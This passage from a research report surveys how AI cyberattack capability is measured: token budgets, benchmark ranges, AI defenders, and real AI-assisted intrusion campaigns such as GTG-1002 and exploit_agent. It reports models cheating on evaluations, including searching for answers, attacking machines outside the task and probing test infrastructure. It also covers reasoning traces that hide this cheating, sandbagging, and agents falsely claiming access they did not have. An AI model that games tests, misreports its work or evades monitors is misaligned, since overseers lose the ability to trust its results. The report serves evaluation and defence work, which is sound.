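The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

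A horizon or success rate is therefore incomplete without its token budget, and a comparison of two models is fair only if they had the same budget. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that a raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the metric has to account for spending. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against computing effort.

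McFadyen and colleagues consider both ends of such a curve useful, the low end for judging attackers with few resources and the high end for judging well-funded ones. For cyberattacks, the two ends differ little in cost. In the March study, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Anyone seriously interested in Tarn Valley's database could afford many such runs, so the high end of the curve is the better guide to the risk.

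Token costs are harder for testers to bear than for attackers, because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five runs each at 50 million tokens, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. The researchers could distinguish successive model generations using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those are often the tasks that matter for a safety assessment.

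### Cheating

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. To distinguish cheating from the hacking that the tests require, AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat, and it does not assume that they intended to deceive.

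AISI counted the attempts by having another language model read each run's reasoning and actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These are minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

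Most attempts to break the rules probably do not change a score. When CAISI searched its own test records in 2025, it found many more attempts than successes. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, models often tried to guess the hidden string and never got it right. But GPT-5 obtained a solution online three times and o3 once, and they received credit for skills they had not used. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to exploit a particular known flaw, several models produced the required effect on the target in some other way, and the automatic grader accepted it.

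A few successful cheats can distort a time horizon badly if they fall on the longest tasks, where there is little other data. The clearest case comes from software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, and calculated the 50% horizon under different scoring rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
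|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs that used a loophole as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it avoided, and excluding them removes several of the long tasks that are most informative. Repeating the affected tasks with the loophole closed would be better, but it takes time and the model may find another loophole.

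### Reading the transcripts

Testers can correct a score only if they know which runs involved cheating, and asking the model is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40%.

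AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a method for reviewing more transcripts. Several language models compare each transcript with a description of the intended solution, and people check whatever the models flag. Testers can then discard a run that involved cheating or mark it as a failure. CAISI recommends starting with model reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the models miss.

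Strict rules can make a model score lower than it would in practice. CAISI once told models not to look up any additional information about a flaw, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. A model that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage. Evaluators must also decide how much internet access to allow. AISI enabled it in one comparison of ranges because a real attacker would have it, whereas CAISI limits internet use in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

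A run with an invalid score can still be evidence of hacking ability. A configuration mistake once made an AISI task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July was also trying to get the solution to a benchmark.

### Scores that are too low

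Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to spot. AISI switches off developers' filters for its tests, but a model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI repeated those tasks until it had usable attempts.

A poor set-up is harder to recognise, because a model with unsuitable prompts or tools can fail in the same way as one that lacks the skill. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. After GPT-5.2-Codex struggled with long attack scenarios, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* cautioned that other scaffolds and prompting strategies might be needed to find the upper limit of its performance. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens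 no longer let a model solve harder tasks. This would distinguish weak models from those that ran out of tokens but would not show whether the prompts were unsuitable.

A model could also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. AISI has also tested ten ways to detect sandbagging. The cheating results are some evidence against widespread sandbagging, because a model that breaks the rules to find a flag is trying to score. It might still hold back on selected tasks, particularly if it recognises that it is being tested.

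METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning during its evaluation and saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. It found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI can detect and report this, it would probably detect something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

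## Tests with defenders, hidden entry points and real networks

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University, the same model found 16.1% of the flaws in a set of web applications and solved 31.7% of the tasks inside simulated company networks. Scores are lower on AgentCyberRange largely because an agent has to find its own entry point, and most of the machines it can see don't help it advance the attack. Other researchers have made their tests harder by lengthening the attack, enlarging the network or adding an AI defender.

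### Finding a way in

The web half of AgentCyberRange contains 110 flaws across 15 real applications, including the publishing system WordPress. Of these flaws, 56 are publicly known and 18 are zero-days, meaning flaws that nobody had disclosed. The researchers planted the other 36 behind ordinary features. In the basic version of the test, the agent receives only the application's address. An attacker who knew only the address of Tarn Valley's ordering website would be in the same position.

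The network half has eight ranges with 156 machines, 113 of which are not on any attack route. The agent receives the address of an entry point and has to break in there first, so these tasks include initial access, which The Last Ones leaves out. Liu and colleagues check each target machine separately, so the 31.7% measures GPT-5.5's average progress, not the share of ranges it finished. Neither half of the benchmark covers phishing, other kinds of deception or attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers.

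The researchers tested six models, each with a coding agent as its scaffold (OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5). Each system had three attempts.

| Model | Web flaws, average attempt | Web flaws, any of three attempts | Network tasks, average attempt | Network tasks, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
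| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Agents usually missed a web flaw because they never reached the page it was on. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. If a flaw appears only after a customer logs in and places an order, an agent has to do both before it can attack the flaw. Conventional web scanners have the same weakness.

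Results also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws over three attempts, but found only 17 of them more than once. On one network, it used a standard attack toolkit and failed to break into a server, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own exploit. An attacker who can retry benefits from this variation, as the "any of three" columns show.

Inside the networks, agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. They also searched too little after breaking into a machine. In one range, a company wiki held the password to a code repository, and the code there would have revealed a flaw in another application. The agents broke into the wiki server but did not search the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), failed in the same way.

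Some of the ranges have defences. The agents coped well with antivirus software. When it deleted a malicious file, they altered the file and regained access. They were much worse at staying unnoticed and kept setting off decoys known as honeypots.

The benchmark also has two easier levels. At the first, Liu and colleagues told the agents which addresses were vulnerable in the web tasks and gave them a map of the network in the network tasks. At the second, they added the type of each web flaw and details of the network's weaknesses. With these hints, GPT-5.5 reached 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. Most of the gain on the web tasks came from knowing which addresses were vulnerable, which confirms that finding the entry point was the main obstacle. The network map alone helped little, because the agents still had to work out which machine to attack from which position.

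### Longer attacks and larger networks

With only eight ranges, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because the attack was long or because one network was awkward. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having AI agents build the ranges. The agents first attacked 239 known flaws one at a time and recorded the access each attack required and gave. The system then linked flaws into chains of three, so that each break-in supplied the access the next one needed. An agent with instructions for every flaw then attempted the whole attack, and the researchers kept the range only if the agent succeeded.

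Of 1,840 candidate ranges, 1,148 passed. They contain 287 different chains, each placed in four networks with about 7 to about 50 visible machines. Four models then had one attempt per range at each level of information, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns.

| Model | First machine, full hints | All three machines, full hints | All three machines, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
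| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

"Full hints" means a map of the network, the identity of each flaw and any passwords the attack required, but no exploit code. "No hints" means only the entry address and the objective.

Even with full hints, between a quarter and almost half of the runs that took the first machine failed to take all three. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". However, Kimi K3's results do not suggest that it got worse as the attack went on. It took the second machine in 64.2% of runs, which means it got from the first machine to the second about 87% of the time, and it got from the second to the third at about the same rate. Breaking into the first machine was harder than either later step. But the runs that reached the later steps probably came disproportionately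 from the easier ranges, which could hide a decline.

Larger networks moderately reduced performance. Going from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered each model's performance by roughly 10 percentage points and increased its tool calls by 51% to 74%. For three of the models, the median run in the largest networks took about an hour, which was the time limit, so lack of time may explain some of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Luna's performance fell almost as much even though it typically stopped after 35 minutes.

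Information mattered far more than size. The map alone raised Kimi K3's success rate from 15.4% to 20.1%, and the flaws and passwords raised it to 55.7%. All the flaws are public, so part of that increase may come from attacks the models memorized in training. The collection probably leaves out some of the harder ranges, since each one was included only if an AI agent had completed it. When Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected ranges with the same instructions, it completed 12.

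### Why the scores are lower than on The Last Ones

Part of the difference comes from where the agent starts. On The Last Ones, an agent doesn't have to find a way in or carry out the first break-in. Agents on AgentCyberRange often failed to find a way in, and the first break-in was Kimi K3's hardest step on RangeFactory.

The completion rate on The Last Ones also covers only one network, whereas AgentCyberRange and RangeFactory average results over many. On AgentCyberRange, the best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. A model with a low average could therefore have a high completion rate on a network that suits it.

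Liu and colleagues give credit for a web flaw only if the agent shows a working attack at the same address as in the answer key. GPT-5.5 received no credit for discovering a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, because the flaw was not in the key. Liu and colleagues also left 12 refused runs out of Claude Opus 4.7's network score, whereas Jiang and colleagues count refusals as failures.

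Finally, the budgets are much tighter. AgentCyberRange allows two hours per task, with at most 500 steps on a network, and RangeFactory allows one hour. AISI's standard limit on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed far more than two hours on Zero Energy, so either time limit would have stopped most of its successful runs before they finished. Neither benchmark's published results include Mythos or a GPT-6 model, and they are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

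### AI attackers against AI defenders

To measure the effect of a defender, researchers need to run the same attack with and without one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on two professional training ranges. One imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other is a military exercise with about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

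The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and it knew only the addresses of the outward-facing machines. The defender had administrator passwords, documentation of the whole network and a 30-minute head start. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in some experiments, and in others it was alias2-mini, a smaller model that the security company Alias Robotics developed for customers who want to run it on their own computers.

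| Range | Defender | Duration | Machines the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 found |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including one outside the original plan |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

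On the enterprise range, the Opus defender changed the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found an administrator's new password in the records of the defender's own commands, and took control of the company's accounts. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the Opus defender. But it changed no staff passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out.

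The military range held out against both attacks, for different reasons. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it completely 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched a part of the network where nothing was happening. In that case, the attacker was stopped mostly by the range's existing protection, including strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

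In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) followed this with 20 experiments on the same two ranges. In each, they told the Opus attacker to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups, such as Russia's APT28 or North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation faced each defender once on each range. All ten experiments on the enterprise range ended in compromise, with the attacker controlling between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, they recorded nine successful defences and one draw. They concluded that network layout was the "dominant factor", ahead of the choice of defender or hacking group.

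This split between the ranges is less clear than it looks. The researchers counted one enterprise experiment as a win for the attacker, although the attacker took over only the two firewalls. They counted one military experiment as a successful defence, although the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

The time limit also favoured the defenders on the military range. Attackers had about five and a half hours, but Opus 4.6 had needed about 48 hours without any defender, and had taken only three machines in its first session of just over four hours. It would probably not have finished in this experiment even unopposed. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. The proper comparison would be an undefended run of the same length. More runs would also not change the fact that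 the researchers compared only two networks, which differ in their passwords as well as their layout.

The finding about passwords is more convincing because the researchers could trace how each attack succeeded. In 8 of the 10 enterprise experiments, the attacker logged in to the defender's device-management software with a password that nobody had changed, then used the software to control other machines. One defender noticed the attack after eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines, while three others never noticed it. Changing the passwords on security tools before the attack helped more than anything the defenders did during it, and Tarn Valley could make that change without any AI.

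Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested defenders on two simpler networks, with 6 and 30 machines. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on the first and 20 of 30 on the second. A defender that protected only one machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use another machine with the same flaw. A single defender with access to every machine reduced the attacker's score to zero on both networks and cost between $1.31 and $6.41 in model usage.

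That result looks better than it is, because on the larger network the defender blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Tarn Valley can't protect its ordering website by taking it offline. The score counted only the flags the attacker missed, not whether customers could still have used the servers.

The attackers were also easier to detect than a careful criminal would be. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told them to be stealthy, but the agents still scanned the networks and guessed passwords in bulk. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they are. Testing two agents together also creates new ways to cheat. In one early experiment, the attacker found the defender's instructions, which included the administrator passwords, on a computer they shared. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

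Most of the researchers behind both papers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attack software and alias2-mini. Both papers also have co-authors from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two training ranges. Balassone and colleagues nevertheless declare no competing interests. The papers recommend on-premise defenders and ranges with active opponents, and both firms would gain if customers took that advice. However, the results are not favourable to alias2-mini, which lost an average of 9.8 machines on the enterprise range, compared with 4.6 for Opus. Readers therefore have more reason to be wary of the papers' favourable interpretation of alias2-mini than of the reported results.

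### The Cyber Weapon Index and the effect of a scaffold

For its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen tried to measure models without any scaffold. Each of the 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, controlled an attacking computer directly and issued one command at a time. Half of the score depends on how far the model got through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the company's Windows domain. Each model tried this with and without a stolen employee password. The other half measures how well the model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. Booz Allen took the results from the network's logs, so a model could not gain points by claiming access it did not have.

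Claude Mythos scored 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the stolen password, Mythos gained full control in every attempt. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 also reached the final stage, but only Mythos did so from outside without a password. About two-thirds of the models reliably got into the network without a password, but most of those stalled before taking full control. The entry point was therefore probably easier to find than many of the flaws in AgentCyberRange.

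Booz Allen describes the network as defended. It had sensors to detect intrusions, and these helped to verify the scores. The Opus defender on the military range responded to attacks, which is a much stronger defence than recording them, so "defended" describes very different conditions in these tests.

The combined score is also an imperfect guide to complete attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, welcomes the test's simplicity but points out that opportunistic attackers still do well with years-old flaws, so they have little need to discover new ones. If the ranking used only the score for progress through the network, Muse Spark 1.1 would rise from fourth to second and Kimi K3 would fall from fifth to eighth.

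Adding a scaffold changed the ranking far more. Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, this was Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th with a score of 13. "Rivaled" is vague, so the exact gain is uncertain, but even an approximate match means that the ranking can't show which models would be dangerous in practice, because real attackers use scaffolds. Booz Allen draws the same conclusion and recommends assessing the whole system. It had not tested Chinese or open-weight models with an optimised harness.

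A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. PentestGPT-V2 did no better than the general coding agents on AgentCyberRange's difficult wiki task. On a commercial training network with 27 flags, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues verified that Opus 4.6 captured 14, both as a single agent and as part of a team. These two tests compared specialised scaffolds with ones that already worked, while Booz Allen compared a good scaffold with none. The first few tools and some memory may provide most of the benefit.

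Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in a press release on 2 September, alongside its own product, Vellox Labs Guile, a defence against autonomous attackers. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified the firm's claim that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. It also found that the report contradicts itself, stating that nine frontier models all scored zero on a real, previously unknown flaw and then that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. These problems cast more doubt on the sales pitch and the flaw-finding half of the index than on the evidence from the network logs.

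In an update on 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 took first place. It gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without the stolen password. By Booz Allen's count, three models had reached the autonomous frontier, up from one in September. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for progress through the network. The best Chinese score in September had been 47, and the best American score was 86. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked special authorisation from their developers, so their attack results do not measure their skill.

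### A live university network

The networks described so far were all simulations. In December 2025, a Stanford-led study tested ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating AI agents, alongside ten professional penetration testers on a university's live network. The network had about 8,000 machines, roughly 160 times as many as the largest RangeFactory networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals.

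This is good evidence that an AI system can find weaknesses in a network that nobody designed as a test, but weaker evidence that it can carry out an end-to-end attack. Penetration testers usually try to find as many weaknesses as they can, whereas someone who wants Tarn Valley's customer database needs one complete route to it. A system could be better than most professionals at finding weaknesses and still fail to reach the database, for example because none of the weaknesses it found led there.

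## Two campaigns run by attackers: GTG-1002 and exploit_agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack organisations that, unlike the university ARTEMIS attacked, had not given permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

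exploit_agent, the system behind Google's November 2026 announcement, attacks websites through recently repaired flaws without waiting for anyone's approval. GTG-1002 covered more stages of an attack, and its operators chose their targets. exploit_agent needed less human involvement, but Google has described this only for part of the attack.

### Who did what in GTG-1002

The operators built a scaffold that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude and tracked the results. Most of its tools were free penetration-testing programs, and the group wrote code mainly to connect them to the model. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

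| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Gave the instruction |
| Initial access | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where each one worked | Authorised their use, particularly on sensitive systems |
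| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In one example from Anthropic, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the systems behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

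In this campaign, Claude acted and a human approved each stage. Within a stage, Claude had a lot of freedom. It worked out by itself which stolen password opened which system, and it could resume an operation days later without anyone explaining the situation again.

Anthropic's report gives the number of targets, which is unusual for a report on real attacks. If a "handful" means three to six, the group breached 10% to 20% of them. This rate isn't comparable with a completion rate on a cyber range, because Anthropic doesn't explain why the other intrusions failed. Some targets may have been well defended, and Claude may have got stuck on others. Anthropic was also closing the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation, which may have cut off attacks that were going well.

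Claude's errors meant the attackers had to check every result. Claude claimed access it did not have and sometimes presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic's best-known finding is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. These are shares of different things, since tactical work presumably means scanning, breaking in and handling data, whereas total effort should also include choosing the targets and building the scaffold. Anthropic does not define a unit for either. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity.

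The 80 to 90% figure is probably an investigator's judgement about who did most of the work, expressed as a percentage. It can't be a simple share of requests, because the campaign produced thousands of requests at its peak, several per second, and a few human approvals would be far less than 1% of that total. It doesn't fit working time well either, since people account for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the time in Anthropic's two examples.

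The estimate of the human share is also more likely to be too low than too high, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If an operator rented servers or tested a password without using Claude, Anthropic's logs might not show it.

Claude decided what to do next based on what it had just found, which is better evidence that it acted autonomously than the request rate Anthropic cites as proof. The rate rules out a person typing each instruction, but ordinary scanning software also sends many requests per second.

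Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of how much the attack depended on people, because it would give the decision to attack a particular ministry about as much weight as one scan of one server. The people in this campaign chose the targets, decided when to risk detection by moving from reconnaissance to attack, and caught Claude's false reports. If nobody had caught those reports, the next stage would sometimes have relied on access that did not exist. Nobody ran the same campaign without these interventions, so the evidence does not show whether it would have collapsed or whether the operators were only being cautious.

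The human share of the work also limits speed. If people do a fraction h of the work and the AI does the rest instantly, an intrusion can be at most 1/h times as fast as one done entirely by hand, which is ten times as fast for a human share of 10% and five times for 20%. But this limit applies to each intrusion separately, and an operator can run many in parallel. At the midpoints of Anthropic's first example, a person spends six minutes for every two and a half hours of Claude's work, so one operator could supervise about 25 intrusions at once. Checking false claims would reduce that number, but it still suggests that the group gained more from attacking many organisations at once than from attacking any one of them faster.

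### How far outsiders can check the account

Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could check against their own records. It also gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign is more cautious and describes a "likely China nexus" actor. The entry isn't independent confirmation, because it cites a single reference for all of the roughly two dozen techniques it lists.

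There are still reasons to believe the main account. Anthropic had the logs of what Claude did, which nobody else except the group had. The report is also partly against Anthropic's interest, because it describes the company's product spying on governments and inventing results. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities. They could have contradicted a serious error, though organisations rarely discuss their breaches in public.

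The uncertainty about attribution matters little for judging what AI can do, because Claude's actions would show the same capability if a criminal gang had directed them. The missing technical details matter more, because without them outsiders can't tell how well defended the breached organisations were. Even an intrusion into a large technology company may have been easy if the group entered through a forgotten, unmonitored server.

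For GTG-1002, CSIS's later description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" is defensible, given how many decisions the operators kept for themselves.

### exploit_agent

Google's Threat Intelligence Group found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system consists of several AI agents connected to both frontier models and locally run ones. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to find the flaw that the update repaired, then drafts an exploit and runs it.

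GTG-1002's operators paused at this step to give their approval. The step is also well suited to running without a human, because a security update reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. On AgentCyberRange, agents missed most web flaws because they never reached the right page. An agent that starts from an update has much less to search, and its exploit may work on every site that has not yet installed the update. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's analysts expect attackers to find working from updates more efficient than looking for unknown flaws.

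Google's claim to have found a first is narrower than the headlines suggest. The Google sentence that Otto quotes covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In an attack on Tarn Valley, that would mean finding the flaw in the ordering website and getting in through it. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and keeping access to a website, but the published accounts do not establish that the agents ran these scripts without help.

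Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the quarterly report that announced the discovery, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's analysts now place the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved (Mancini, 2026).

The most important unknown is how well exploit_agent works. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The server contained data stolen from victims, but some of it may have come from the password-guessing scripts rather than the AI's exploits. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in the configuration file calls exploit_agent a "pilot", so Google may have found it at an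 early stage.

Many AI-written exploits do not work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them failed and that AI had probably written them. If exploit_agent's drafts were similar, it would have needed many attempts for each success, but an unattended system can keep trying.

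There is little evidence about who ran the system. Google attributes it to Russian speakers because of comments in its files, but has not named a group or a state. One comment is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models in the file, "not in the chat". A coding assistant might have written that to the person it was helping, in which case the use of Russian would reveal little more than the user's language. The comment does show that a person set up the system and supplied the models.

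An earlier case, JadePuffer, can reasonably be called the first. Check Point Research lists it as a ransomware operation in which a language model conducted an intrusion without direct human control. The model entered through a known flaw in an exposed server, reached a company's working database, copied selected information, deleted the database and issued an extortion demand. These steps run from initial access to the final objective, which is more than the sentence quoted from Google covers. JadePuffer was a single intrusion through an exposed system, and it does not show how often such attempts fail.

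### ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI

Attackers can use existing open-source tools instead of building a system like exploit_agent. ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI are scaffolds for penetration testing, but people can also use them against systems without the owners' permission. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on defending against ARTEX and similar tools. Two weeks later, as Markovic reports, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

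Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that Check Point researchers identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were still live and publicly accessible. Some of these systems presumably belong to legitimate testers. Ten had exposed their entire databases by mistake, so the researchers could read the operators' instructions and see what the agents did next.

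Operators typically set an objective, then left the agents alone except to ask about progress or change a priority. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operators set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, or about 1,400 messages per objective and 1,700 per finding. Across the exposed systems, agents gained control of servers, opened databases and obtained credentials for cloud services. In one case, they independently compromised a supplier to reach others.

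The cryptocurrency campaign nevertheless earned nothing. The agents sometimes took a successful reply from a payment service as proof that they had stolen the money. Claude also gave GTG-1002's operators false reports, but they checked the results. Nobody did so during the cryptocurrency campaign. Removing the human saved labour but also removed the person most likely to notice that the money had not arrived. This is only one campaign, and other operators could add an automatic check of the account balance, so false reports may not hold attackers back for long.

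Most of the exposed systems used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, and three had American models configured. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the only model whose safeguards the researchers saw interfere with an operator's work, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The refusal therefore did not end the campaign and at most left the attacker with a less capable model.

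The reported cases involving the other two frameworks reach different stages:

- **CAIRN.** An attacker used it in the American aerospace intrusion that Google reported. Paganini (2026), in *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation*, reports that Amazon found CAIRN agents attacking universities. Without human guidance, they discovered a previously unknown flaw and gained root access, which is full control of a machine.
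- **PentAGI.** From late August to early October, an attacker used a customised version to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses. As reported, that is reconnaissance only.

Amazon's case matters because no security update was needed to reveal the flaw. It also weakens the view that autonomous attackers can only repeat what is already public, though gaining root access to one machine still falls short of obtaining a university's research data.

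Google found that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traffic and code behind, much as the agents on AgentCyberRange kept setting off decoys. These traces are a serious weakness against a company with staff who respond to alerts at night, but if the company has no such staff, a fast attack may be over before anyone reads the log. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve.

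### Many victims or one chosen target

exploit_agent looks for any site that runs a vulnerable application. GTG-1002 set out to get into particular organisations. These are different problems, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

Mass exploitation works even with a tiny success rate. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used Claude Code and another AI agent to help exploit a single known flaw. The operation scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. If "millions" means at least two million, no more than about one target in 2,000 was exploited. At those odds, an attacker who targeted only Tarn Valley would almost certainly get nothing. After the break-ins, the human operator sorted through the victims, checked the stolen data and chose which victims to concentrate on.

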